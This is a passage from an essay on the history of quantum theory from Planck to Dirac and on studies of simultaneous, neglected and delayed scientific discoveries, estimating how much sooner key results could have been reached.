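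A year later the German gas and water trade asked Helmholtz for a reliable unit of brightness. Gas and electric lighting were competing for customers, but no one could compare lamps fairly. The best practical standard in Germany was a small lamp that burned amyl acetate, and its brightness varied with humidity and air pressure. A hot black body would be a better standard because its light depends only on its temperature. *Revisiting the Quantum Discontinuity* (Büttner, Darrigol and colleagues, 2000) traces the measurements behind quantum theory to this commercial problem. It suggests that the theory began in the Reichsanstalt's optics laboratory, five miles from the lecture room where Max Planck announced it.

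Otto Lummer and Ferdinand Kurlbaum began by improving the bolometer. They rolled platinum together with a layer of silver ten times as thick until the platinum was about a micrometre thick, cut the sheet into a winding strip, and dissolved the silver in acid. The most sensitive bolometers of this kind detected a ten-millionth of a degree and took about 8 seconds per reading, compared with about 100 for Langley's.

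Experimenters also needed a truly black object to measure. They had been using metal sheets covered with soot, which are black only over a limited range of wavelengths and temperatures. In 1895 Wien and Lummer proposed using a heated cavity with a hole, as Kirchhoff had suggested more than three decades earlier. Lummer later called the step from Kirchhoff's argument to the experiment tiny and found it curious that it had taken so long. Around 1880 the Danish physicist Christian Christiansen had also noticed that holes drilled in a metal cube behaved like small black spots. Still, a cavity would have been of little use without a good detector, so any estimate of how much sooner the experiment could have been done should start with Langley's bolometer, which makes the wait 14 years instead of 36.

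By 1898 Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim had built cavities that they cooled with liquid air or heated with boiling water, molten saltpetre or gas. Lummer and Kurlbaum then built an electrically heated one. A current of about 100 amperes through a thin platinum cylinder heated a porcelain tube inside it to about 1,500 °C.

### October to December 1900

In 1896 Wien had proposed a formula for the whole curve. With λ for the wavelength, T for the temperature, and C and c₂ for constants, it makes the intensity

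C λ⁻⁵ e^(−c₂/λT).

Planck, a professor in Berlin, thought in 1899 that he had derived Wien's formula from thermodynamics and electromagnetism. Earlier that year, Lummer and Pringsheim had found hints of a disagreement between the formula and their measurements, which covered wavelengths up to 6 micrometres, and by November they called it systematic. But Friedrich Paschen in Hannover, whose measurements were just as careful, found that the formula worked well. The experimenters fitted the formula's constants to their own readings, which made a small mismatch hard to interpret.

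Heinrich Rubens ended the dispute by measuring much longer waves. Certain crystals strongly reflect a narrow band of infrared and very little else, so after several reflections only that band remains. Rubens had developed this method of "residual rays" with the American Ernest Nichols in 1897. Fluorite isolates waves of about 24 and 32 micrometres, and rock salt waves of about 51. In the summer of 1900 Rubens and Kurlbaum used the method on a hot cavity and found the intensity at these wavelengths to be nearly proportional to the temperature.

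On Sunday 7 October Rubens and his wife visited Planck, and Rubens mentioned the result. Planck found a new formula that evening and sent it to him on a postcard. A day or two later Rubens came back to say that it fitted perfectly. The new formula makes the intensity

C λ⁻⁵ / (e^(c₂/λT) − 1).

The only difference is the −1. When c₂/λT is large, the exponential is so large that the −1 hardly matters. At long wavelengths and high temperatures, the exponential is close to 1, so subtracting 1 removes most of it. With the modern value of c₂, about 14,388 micrometre-kelvins, the two formulas differ as follows.

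| Wavelength at 1,500 K | Wien's formula falls below Planck's by |
|---|---|
| 0.6 micrometres (orange light) | 0.00001% |
| 2 micrometres (near the peak) | 0.8% |
| 6 micrometres (limit of the early 1899 measurements) | 20% |
| 24 micrometres (fluorite) | 67% |
| 51 micrometres (rock salt) | 83% |

*Arithmetic from the two formulas.*

The rock-salt measurements were decisive for another reason. When a cavity is heated from 500 to 1,500 K, its radiation at 51 micrometres should grow by a factor of about 1.5 according to Wien's formula and 3.7 according to Planck's, and no choice of C can remove that difference. Paschen also reported strong deviations from Wien's formula in 1901, according to *Kritisches zur schwarzen Strahlung*.

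Planck could move so fast because he had spent five years on the problem. He imagined a cavity with perfectly reflecting walls that contained a set of electrical resonators, each vibrating at one frequency ν, and he had worked out how the average energy U of a resonator determines the radiation around it. Thermodynamics relates this energy to the resonator's entropy S, a measure of disorder, by dS/dU = 1/T. In modern notation, with k for Boltzmann's constant and h for the constant now named after Planck, Wien's formula implies

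d²S/dU² = −k/(hνU).

Rubens's result, that U is proportional to T for long waves, implies −k/U² instead. Planck wrote down a simple expression that turns into each of these in the right place:

d²S/dU² = −k/(U(hν + U)).

If U is much smaller than hν, this is Wien's case, and if U is much larger it is Rubens's. Integrating it gives U = hν/(e^(hν/kT) − 1), which leads to the new formula. Planck presented it to the German Physical Society on 19 October, and in Planck (1900), *On an improvement of Wien's equation for the spectrum*, the text of the talk, he admits that he had told the same society Wien's law must be true. (Researchers have since asked language models to explain the same data, in experiments described in a later section.)

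The reasoning delay for the formula was a few hours, but the explanation took Planck until 14 December. He borrowed a method from Boltzmann, who had calculated the entropy of a gas by counting the ways its molecules could share their energy. Planck divided the energy of N resonators into P equal elements of size hν and counted the ways to distribute them. There are (N − 1 + P)!/((N − 1)! P!) ways. Two resonators can share three elements in four ways: three and none, two and one, one and two, or none and three. Boltzmann's elements dropped out of his final result, but Planck could get his formula only if his elements kept a definite size. From the measurements, he calculated a value of h within about one per cent of today's.

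Planck introduced quanta in response to infrared measurements, and physicists recognised only later that older physics predicted an infinite amount of ultraviolet radiation. Many textbooks say instead that he introduced quanta to avoid this absurd prediction, but Kragh rejects that version in *Max Planck*.

### Whether Planck meant energy to be discrete

Historians disagree about whether Planck believed in December 1900 that a resonator can have only the energies 0, hν, 2hν and so on. If he did not, someone else introduced the central idea of quantum theory five or six years later.

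The historian Martin Klein took the traditional view that energy quanta entered physics on 14 December 1900, though he thought Planck did not grasp how radical they were (*Max Planck and the Beginnings of the Quantum Theory*, 1961). Thomas Kuhn argued against this view in a 1978 book. Planck had related the resonators to the radiation using ordinary electromagnetic theory, in which energy varies continuously, so he would have contradicted himself by making it jump. Kuhn also pointed out that the count comes out the same if a resonator "with two elements" has any energy between 2hν and 3hν. In his 1906 lectures, Planck described the elements as intervals of this kind, and it would be odd if he had believed in jumps in 1900 and given them up by 1906.

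Planck wrote that if dividing the total energy by hν does not give a whole number, one can use a nearby whole number. Few of Klein's allies quote this sentence. Someone who believed that resonators hold only whole energy elements would hardly have needed that allowance.

But Olivier Darrigol, in his essay for Büttner and colleagues, points out a gap in Kuhn's argument. If Planck had been following Boltzmann as closely as Kuhn thought, the size of the elements would have disappeared from his result and he would have got the wrong formula. Darrigol, drawing on earlier work by Allan Needell, thinks Planck reinterpreted Boltzmann's counting as a measure of disorder in the hidden workings of a resonator, about which he deliberately assumed very little. Planck did not introduce jumps or insist on continuity, and he suspected that h was a sign of something unknown about small-scale physics.

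This reading seems the most convincing, and others have moved towards it. In *Quantization Conditions, 1900–1927*, Duncan and Janssen (2020) also hold that Planck let his resonators have any energy, and they credit Einstein with showing in 1906 that the derivation works only if their energies are restricted to certain values. In *Planck's radiation law, the light quantum, and the prehistory of indistinguishability*, Passon and Grebe-Ellis (2017) report the historian Stephen Brush's remark that Kuhn's interpretation is accepted by "those historians of physics who have read Planck's 1900 papers".

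### Einstein and the Solvay meeting

Einstein was 21 when Planck published his formula. His letters to his future wife, Mileva Marić, show that in March 1901 he was already wondering whether Planck's resonators could explain how solids store heat. In May he was reading about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He published on the photoelectric effect in 1905 and on heat in solids in 1907.

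Büttner and colleagues argue that these early ideas were not yet discoveries, because Einstein gave them up easily and had no proof that they conflicted with ordinary physics. To find the conflict, he imagined a box containing radiation, resonators and a gas. In a gas at a steady temperature, each independent kind of motion has the same average energy, which depends only on the temperature. The resonators collide with the gas, so by ordinary mechanics each must have an average energy of kT, whatever its frequency. Planck's formula gives high-frequency resonators much less. The number of possible vibrations in the box also grows without limit at high frequencies, so equal shares would add up to infinite energy. Planck's formula was right, so something in ordinary physics had to be wrong. The argument used no new measurements, and a faster thinker could have finished it in 1901.

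Einstein's 1905 argument for light quanta used even older material, Wien's radiation formula, which had been in print for nine years. Einstein asked how likely it is that all the radiation in a box will happen to gather in a fraction f of the volume. For a gas of n independent molecules, the probability is fⁿ. For radiation of frequency ν that obeys Wien's formula, which is accurate at high frequencies, it is f raised to the power E/hν, where E is the total energy. The radiation therefore behaves like E/hν separate particles, each with energy hν.

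His theory of 1907 explained an anomaly that was older still. A given number of atoms of almost any solid needs the same amount of heat to warm it by one degree, a rule that Pierre Dulong and Alexis Petit had found in 1819. Diamond is an exception. In the 1870s Heinrich Weber, later Einstein's physics professor in Zurich, found that diamond needs only about a quarter of the expected heat at room temperature but more than nine-tenths of it near 1,000 °C. Einstein supposed that the atoms vibrate at a frequency ν and take up energy only in steps of hν. In a cold solid most atoms cannot get enough energy for even one step, so the solid takes up little heat. The atoms of diamond are light and tightly bound, so they vibrate fast and their steps are large. With x = hν/kT, Einstein's formula for the fraction of the expected heat is

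x²eˣ/(eˣ − 1)².

If hν/k is 1,320 K for diamond, this comes to 24 per cent at 300 K and 91 per cent at 985 °C.

Few physicists followed Einstein at first. Klein notes in *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work* that Planck himself sent no further paper on heat radiation to the *Annalen der Physik* for almost a decade. New measurements changed opinion. Around 1910 the Berlin chemist Walther Nernst measured several solids at very low temperatures and found that their heat capacities fell roughly as Einstein had predicted. Nernst then persuaded the Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay to pay for a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels in the autumn of 1911. According to Büttner and colleagues, it was the first international meeting at which physicists widely agreed that Planck's formula required changes to the foundations of physics. General agreement came about five years after Einstein's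 1906 argument, and part of that time went into building apparatus.

Light quanta took much longer to gain acceptance. Robert Millikan had confirmed Einstein's equation for the photoelectric effect by 1916, but he still rejected the particles it was based on. He had reason to doubt them, because a century of experiments had shown light spreading, bending and interfering as waves do, and no one could explain how particles would do the same. Einstein himself wavered, writing in a letter of November 1910 that he had high hopes of solving the radiation problem without light quanta, even if he had to give up the conservation of energy.

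### Bohr and the hydrogen lines

Hot hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp wavelengths. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found that a simple formula reproduces the visible ones, which in modern form is

1/λ = R(1/4 − 1/n²), with n = 3, 4, 5 and so on.

For n = 3, the formula gives the red line at 656 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). The formula was extremely accurate, but nobody could explain it for 28 years.

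In 1913 Niels Bohr assumed that the electron in a hydrogen atom circles the nucleus only in certain orbits. He eventually specified these by requiring the electron's angular momentum (mass times speed times radius) to be a whole number n times h/2π. The allowed energies are then −13.6/n² electronvolts, and the atom emits light when the electron drops from one orbit to a lower one. A drop from the third orbit to the second releases 13.6 × (1/4 − 1/9), or 1.89 electronvolts, the energy of a light quantum with a wavelength of 656 nanometres. Bohr could also calculate Balmer's constant R from h and the charge and mass of the electron.

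Poor reasoning explains little of the 28-year delay, because Bohr needed three things that no one knew of in 1885: the electron (1897), Planck's constant (1900) and the nucleus, which Ernest Rutherford proposed in 1911 after his colleagues saw some alpha particles bounce back from gold foil. All three had been available for only two years when Bohr explained Balmer's formula. By his own account, he had not thought about the formula until a colleague mentioned it in early 1913, and then the rest came quickly. So perhaps a month or a year of the delay was avoidable.

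Arnold Sommerfeld extended Bohr's theory to elliptical orbits in 1915 and 1916, but physicists at first overlooked some existing mathematics that suited the problem. According to Duncan and Janssen, the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild noticed that the new quantum rules were easy to state in variables astronomers already used for planetary orbits. He told Sommerfeld in March 1916 and soon explained how an electric field splits the hydrogen lines. Planck was working on the same rules and might have reached the same result months earlier if he had known the astronomers' method.

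Sommerfeld also derived the right formula for a fine splitting of the hydrogen lines, and physicists took this as strong support for his orbits. The formula was right partly by luck, because two errors cancelled. He didn't know about the electron's spin, which contributes to the splitting, and he had the wrong values for its angular momentum. A better reasoner might not have noticed the errors in 1916, since the formula agreed with the measurements.

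### From Stern and Gerlach to Dirac

In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field. Classical physics predicts a broad smear, because the atoms' magnetism can point in any direction, but the beam split in two. The experiment took about a year of difficult work in Frankfurt while inflation was ruining German laboratories, and their colleague Max Born helped pay for it by giving public lectures on relativity. The split comes from the electron's spin, which was then unknown, and most physicists read the result as a victory for the Bohr–Sommerfeld theory. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed spin in 1925 to explain some puzzling spectra. They did not use the silver beam as evidence, and several years passed before anyone connected the two.

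Arthur Compton's experiment of 1923 convinced most sceptics that light quanta were real. He scattered X-rays off graphite and found that some came out with a longer wavelength. If an X-ray is a particle that hits an electron as one billiard ball hits another, it loses energy, and its wavelength grows by (h/mc)(1 − cos θ), where h is Planck's constant, m the electron's mass, c the speed of light and θ the angle of scattering. At a right angle the increase is 2.4 trillionths of a metre, about 3 per cent of the wavelength he was using. The test needed an X-ray spectrometer, which William Henry Bragg and his son had developed only in 1913. Even after Compton's result, Bohr and two colleagues suggested in 1924 that energy might be conserved only on average, which would have made light particles unnecessary. Experiments in 1925 that detected the scattered X-ray and the electron together ruled this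 out, about twenty years after light quanta were first proposed.

Louis de Broglie reasoned that if light waves behave as particles, particles might behave as waves. In 1923 he proposed that anything with momentum p has a wavelength h/p. This explains Bohr's orbits. If a whole number n of wavelengths must fit around a circle of radius r, then 2πr = nh/p, so the angular momentum pr is nh/2π, which is Bohr's rule. De Broglie had no new data. He used Einstein's relativity and light quanta, both from 1905, and Bohr's rule had lacked an explanation since 1913. American experiments of the early 1920s had already produced odd patterns of electrons reflected from metal, but the experimenters did not suspect waves. Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer demonstrated that electrons behave as waves in 1927.

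Werner Heisenberg came to quantum mechanics by another route. Duncan and Janssen trace his 1925 paper to the problem of how materials bend light. The bending becomes irregular near the frequencies that atoms absorb, as one would expect if something in the atom vibrated at those frequencies. But in Bohr's atom the electron circles at a different frequency from the light it absorbs. In 1924 Hendrik Kramers, Bohr's assistant, found a formula for the bending in which every quantity belongs to a pair of energy levels instead of a single orbit. Heisenberg dropped the orbits and kept tables of these paired quantities. When he multiplied two tables, the result depended on the order. Born recognised the tables as matrices, which mathematicians had studied since the 1850s. With Pascual Jordan, he wrote the central rule of the new theory as pq − qp = h/2πi, where q is position and i is the square root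 of −1.

Erwin Schrödinger built on de Broglie's work instead, and in early 1926 he published an equation for the electron's wave. A wave held near a nucleus can take only certain forms, much as a violin string can sound only certain notes, and these forms have the energies in Bohr's model. He soon showed that his theory and Heisenberg's are equivalent. Neither agreed with relativity. In 1928 Dirac published an equation that did, and the electron's spin followed from it without any extra assumption.

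### How much sooner it could have happened

| Step | Last thing it needed | Wait in years | What held it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity measurements, 1895 | bolometer, 1881 | 14 | idea |
| Planck's formula, 1900 | far-infrared data, 1900 | 0 | measurement |
| Light quanta, 1905 | Wien's formula, 1896 | 9 | idea, then acceptance until about 1925 |
| Heat capacity of solids, 1907 | Planck's formula, 1900 | 7 | idea |
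| Solvay meeting, 1911 | low-temperature data, 1910 | 1 | acceptance |
| Bohr's atom, 1913 | nucleus, 1911 | 2 | measurement |
| Stern–Gerlach, 1922 | prediction of the split, 1916 | 6 | measurement |
| Compton, 1923 | X-ray spectrometer, 1913 | 10 | measurement |
| Matter waves, 1923 | light quanta and relativity, 1905 | 18 | idea |
| Heisenberg, 1925 | Kramers's formula, 1924 | 1 | idea |
| Schrödinger, 1926 | matter waves, 1923 | 3 | idea |
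| Dirac, 1928 | wave equation and spin, 1926 | 2 | idea |

*Waits are arithmetic from the dates, and the choice of "last thing needed" is a judgment.*

The waits overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. It is more useful to find when everything needed for Schrödinger's equation was available. The equation needed the electron's charge and mass, Planck's constant, the nucleus, de Broglie's relation (which depended on nothing later than 1905) and the mathematics of vibrating bodies, which was well developed by the 1870s. The nucleus came last, in 1911. Calculating the hydrogen lines requires no later measurement, and Balmer's formula was already available to check the result. A capable reasoner could have developed wave mechanics in about 1912, some 14 years early. Getting there from Planck's formula would have taken 12 years instead of 26, a compression factor of about 2.

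That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because nobody in 1912 knew that electron orbits were the wrong picture. Physicists learned this by trying for ten years to make orbits work for helium and for atoms in magnetic fields, and failing. However, the helium spectrum and the anomalous magnetic splittings had been on record since the 1890s, and the failures came from calculations that a faster reasoner could have finished much sooner.

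Einstein's formula for solids might have been found 30 years earlier. In 1877 Boltzmann counted the states of a gas by treating energy as if it came in small packets, then let the size of the packets shrink to zero. Nauenberg, in *Approaches to studying our history*, identifies this paper as Planck's source for the idea of discrete energy. Anyone who had kept the packets finite and applied the same counting to vibrating atoms would have arrived at Einstein's formula, and Weber's diamond measurements were available to test it. But in 1877 the formula would have looked like a strange assumption with one adjustable number, and a sceptic could have explained the measurements by supposing that carbon atoms clump together when cold. To make the formula convincing, someone had to find the same packets in a second phenomenon, and the obvious candidate was heat radiation.

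The cavity measurements might have come sooner too. If someone had pointed Langley's bolometer at a hot cavity in 1881, and the work had then taken the five years it took after 1895, Planck's formula would date from 1886. That date is optimistic, since the far-infrared methods were new as well. An earlier formula would also have done little to speed up the theory of the atom, which still depended on the discoveries of the electron and the nucleus.

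## Statistics of simultaneous, neglected and delayed discoveries

Heisenberg and Schrödinger arrived at equivalent versions of quantum mechanics about six months apart. Without Heisenberg, physicists would probably still have had a working theory in 1926.

Sociologists draw a general argument from multiple discoveries like this one, or "multiples". When several people independently reach a result within a few years, losing any one of them would have delayed it only until the next one published. The date of the discovery must therefore depend mostly on what they shared, such as journals and instruments, and less on how able each of them was.

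### Counting multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. They searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901 (Kelly 2010). Five people claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed the electric railway. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place.

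Robert Merton and Elinor Barber later examined 264 multiples, and Merton published the counts in 1961. In about a fifth, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were at least ten years apart. In that third, losing the first discoverer could have delayed the discovery by a decade or more. These intervals are probably too short to represent science as a whole, because once someone publishes a result, most people who might have found it independently read about it and stop looking. Long intervals therefore appear mainly where later discoverers hadn't heard of the first result.

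Merton proposed that all discoveries are potential multiples, so the ones made only once need explaining. Brooke reports Merton's argument that scientists hurry to publish because they expect a rival to make the same discovery, so a single discovery is a multiple that someone forestalled. This is hard to refute, because the first publication removes the evidence that a rival would have succeeded. Merton called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible", as quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014). He was more careful in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), which notes that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed.

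Chance alone can produce similar counts. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. With an average of one hand per apple, the fraction of apples that exactly k hands reach is about e⁻¹/k!, which is a Poisson distribution.

| People who made the discovery | Merton's cases | Price's apples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
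| 1 | not counted | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

*The last column is arithmetic, rounded.*

In Price's orchard model, where apples stand for discoveries, multiples are common although no particular discovery is inevitable, and more than a third of the apples are never picked. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who worked on chance models of this kind for decades, treats chance as the primary cause of discovery, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times raising or lowering the odds. Most multiples have only two discoverers. If success were nearly certain for anyone who worked on a ripe problem, a problem with ten people on it would usually have about ten. Publication explains some of the difference, because the other eight stop once the result is published. The most interesting number is how many discoveries nobody makes.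 Counts of multiples can't determine it, because models that predict the same numbers of pairs and triplets can predict different numbers of missed discoveries.

In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) found more of the largest groups of simultaneous discoverers than the chance model's Poisson distribution predicts. They found this excess in Merton's data, in Simonton's list of 1,434 multiple discoveries and in records of protein structures. The likely reason is that some problems attract many researchers.

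### How often someone else would have found it

Lists of multiples cannot show how common they are, because nobody compiles a matching list of discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects estimates of the rate. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. On their current project, 1.2 per cent said it had already happened. If they were on average halfway through, the risk per project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit nearly all their protein structures in a shared database before publication, so Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could identify duplicated work directly. They found it for 2.9 per cent of proteins.

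Clancy turns these rates into odds of rediscovery. Suppose a scientist abandons a project, and each year there is a 2 to 3 per cent chance that someone else publishes the result. The chance that nobody publishes it for 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54 to 67 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, which Clancy thinks plausible for problems that everyone recognises as important, the chance of a 20-year delay falls to 12 per cent. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to be delayed, since few people are looking for them.

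The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but nobody knows whether it does. Periods when scientists could not read each other's work give a rough check. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics diverged. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis described a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and no one he asked in America could solve. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

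Henry Cavendish provides a cleaner test, because he left many of his results unpublished and so could not discourage anyone from looking for them. *Classics in Historiography of Science* repeats Merton's observation that other people made the same discoveries anyway, though some took a long time. Cavendish established the inverse-square law of electric force around 1773, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published it in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found what we now call Ohm's law, that the current through a conductor is proportional to the voltage, which Georg Ohm published in 1827. Ohm had batteries and a magnetic needle to measure the current, while Cavendish discharged electrical jars through his own body and compared the shocks. As Merton thought, the discovery did not depend on Cavendish, but an exceptionally able person made it 46 years earlier with worse equipment.

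### Whether the discoverers found the same thing

Thomas Kuhn questioned one of the most famous simultaneous discoveries in a 1959 essay on the conservation of energy. He listed twelve people who had grasped at least part of the idea by the 1840s. Robert Mayer, a ship's doctor, started from the unusually bright blood of sailors in the tropics. James Joule measured how much heat a falling weight produces when it turns a paddle in water. William Grove and Michael Faraday believed that heat, electricity and motion could turn into one another, but did not give a general rate of conversion. Kuhn concluded that these people had found different pieces of a theory that physicists put together afterwards. If one of them had never done the work, a piece of the theory might therefore have been missing, even with the others' contributions.

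Computer searches for multiples have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues count influential papers as the same discovery if later work cites them in place of the same earlier paper. This sensibly pairs Alan Turing with Alonzo Church, who both showed in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic. It also pairs Watson and Crick's paper on DNA with one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. Li and colleagues call these two papers independent, although Watson and Crick had used Franklin's measurements. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 64 of 80 papers examined were simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of the 64, however, the same authors had spread their findings over several publications, leaving 34 independent discoveries.

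People can also influence each other without a citation. *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024) points out that half-formed ideas travel as gossip until they reach someone ready to act on them. Hilbert, for example, had heard Einstein lecture before their near tie in 1915. Scientists themselves used to be suspicious. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1970) found that 92 per cent of the multiples in his sample from before 1700 led to serious disputes over priority, compared with 33 per cent in the first half of the twentieth century.

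### Special relativity

Historians still argue about whether more than one person discovered special relativity independently. In the late nineteenth century physicists thought light was a wave in the ether, a substance that filled all space. The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so light should have seemed to travel at slightly different speeds in different directions. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference and found none.

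The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz suggested in 1892, as George FitzGerald had in 1889, that objects moving through the ether shrink just enough to hide the effect. He wanted the equations of electricity and magnetism to keep their form for a moving observer, and this also required replacing the time t with a "local time" that depends on position. By 1904 he had the full set of rules for a speed v along the x direction, where c is the speed of light:

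x′ = (x − vt)/√(1 − v²/c²)

t′ = (t − vx/c²)/√(1 − v²/c²)

Lorentz regarded t′, his "local time", as a mathematical convenience. In 1900 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had already given it a physical meaning. He imagined two observers a distance L apart who move through the ether and set their clocks by exchanging flashes of light, assuming that the light takes equally long in both directions. Because the observers are moving, it takes L/(c − v) one way and L/(c + v) the other, so their clocks disagree by half the difference. This is about Lv/c², the term in Lorentz's local time. On 5 June 1905 Poincaré presented a corrected version of Lorentz's theory and noted that applying its transformation rules twice gives another rule of the same kind.

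Einstein's paper reached the *Annalen der Physik* on 30 June. It contained the same rules, but he derived them from two assumptions: that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that light always has the same speed. His theory did not need the ether. It treated a moving observer's time as being as real as anyone else's, while Poincaré continued to distinguish true time from apparent time. Lorentz later said that he had failed mainly because he clung to the idea that only the variable t was the true time.

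The historian Edmund Whittaker gave most of the credit for special relativity to Lorentz and Poincaré in 1953. Most historians credit Einstein, because they consider the new understanding of time to be the discovery. Both sides can accept the same estimate of how much later the theory would have come without Einstein. Physicists would have had the equations in the same month, but they might have waited years longer for the interpretation, since Poincaré had all the ingredients and lived until 1912 without reaching it. The three did not work fully independently, because Einstein had read Lorentz's book of 1895 and Poincaré's of 1902. Near the end of his life, Einstein wrote that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

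### Reasoners outside the human range

When two people make the same discovery a short time apart, the gap shows that both were close to the limit of what people with their training could do at the time, but not how much sooner a much abler mind could have made it. Heisenberg and Schrödinger, both excellent physicists, formulated quantum mechanics six months apart. A more capable reasoner might have saved closer to 14 years, since wave mechanics was within reach by about 1912.

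Merton thought that a great scientist's discoveries would all have been made eventually, but by a considerable number of lesser scientists. In his 1961 paper he counted 32 multiples that the physicist Lord Kelvin shared with 30 other people. If one person can stand in for about thirty capable scientists, the argument from multiples gives no reason to think that Kelvin reached the limit of scientific ability.

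### Results that waited

Some discoveries went unused even though people had the means to make or understand them. Gregor Mendel's work on peas is the standard example. He crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones, and all the offspring had round seeds. When these plants fertilised themselves, they produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel proposed that a plant has two factors for each trait and passes on one of them at random. A quarter of the seeds then receive two wrinkled factors, and only those are wrinkled.

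Gregor Mendel published his pea experiments in 1866. In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results within a few months of each other and drew attention to his paper. Scientists could have avoided much of the 34-year delay by reading the literature better. Charles Darwin had crossed two forms of snapdragon and in 1868 reported 88 plants of one kind and 37 of the other in the second generation, but he didn't see what the numbers meant. Anyone who doubted Mendel could have repeated the pea experiment in two summers.

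Mendel's experiment could also have been done sooner. In the 1820s, John Goss noticed that a lost seed colour reappeared in his peas, but he did not count them. He had everything he needed to do the experiment except the question Mendel was asking.

A careful botanist in 1870 still had reasons to hesitate before accepting Mendel's theory. Many traits, such as human height, seem to blend in offspring. Mendel's next experiments, on hawkweeds, did not give the same ratios because hawkweeds usually produce seed without fertilisation, which no one knew at the time. Biologists had not yet described how chromosomes separate when cells divide, so Mendel's factors had no visible counterpart. A capable reasoner would probably have taken the pea results seriously, but would have wanted more experiments before applying the theory to every living thing.

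Mathematics offers cases without this complication, since a proof needs no further data. One is the branching process, a model in which each individual leaves a random number of descendants, and the usual question is whether the line dies out. *Re-inventing Willis* traces it to Irénée-Jules Bienaymé and Antoine Augustin Cournot in the 1840s. Francis Galton and Henry Watson worked on it again in the 1870s to study the extinction of surnames, and Watson wrongly concluded that every surname must disappear. Over the next 70 years, researchers reinvented the model for genes, telephone traffic, electron multipliers, polymers and nuclear chain reactions. Someone who knew Bienaymé's work could have spared Galton, Watson and the later researchers some of this repeated effort.

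In *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015), Qing Ke, Emilio Ferrara, Filippo Radicchi and Alessandro Flammini searched systematically for "sleeping beauties", papers that attract little attention for years and then a great deal. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they took how far the actual count fell below the line and divided it by that count, or by 1 if the count was zero. The sum was the paper's score. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. By this formula, a paper with no citations until it receives 100 in the fiftieth year after publication scores 2,450. Among more than 22 million papers, they found a continuous range of scores with many high values and no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and the rest.

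The highest-scoring papers suggest that better reading would have saved less time than the long waits imply. One is a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, which became popular after physicists isolated graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, in 2004. Another, Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on summarising data with many variables, described a method that was of limited use before computers. Chemists and statisticians could read these papers but had little reason to use them. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on the strange connections between distant particles is a better candidate for a real delay, since physicists could have asked much earlier how to test its argument, as John Bell did in 1964. Counting the years before each paper was widely cited gives an upper limit on the time lost in known cases, but leaves out papers that are still overlooked and ideas that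 nobody wrote down.

### Funerals and Nobel Prizes

Planck complained that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested a similar idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 leading life scientists who died while still active, and compared their fields with similar ones whose leading scientists survived. After a leading scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the person who died published about 8 per cent more, drew on different earlier work, and were unusually likely to write highly cited papers.

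Few of the stars had been in a position to block rivals' grants or papers, so outsiders seem mostly to have stayed away by choice. A researcher who didn't mind offending a famous professor could have entered sooner. But Azoulay and his colleagues measured who publishes in a field, not how long specialists took to accept a correct result. The stars may have been right about most things, and an increase of 8 per cent is too small to suggest that they were keeping out a large amount of work.

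The wait for a Nobel Prize has grown much longer. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Francesco Becattini and colleagues, 2014) examines how often the prize came more than 20 years after the discovery.

| Field | Before 1940 | Since 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 15% | 52% |
| Physiology or medicine | 24% | 45% |

The growing delay between discoveries and their Nobel Prizes does not show that scientists are taking longer to accept new results. Each field has one prize a year for at most three people, while the number of scientists has increased enormously, so good work now waits longer for a prize. Specialists often accept a result decades before it wins. In other cases the delay is due to a lack of evidence. Peter Higgs and François Englert received the physics prize in 2013, the year after physicists announced that they had found the Higgs boson.

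## Studies of instruments as a cause of discovery

Some historians and physicists think that most discoveries have to wait for equipment, as the discovery of the Higgs boson did, and that new fields usually start with a new tool. If they are right, a capable reasoner limited to existing equipment would soon run short of new things to explain.

### Tools first or ideas first

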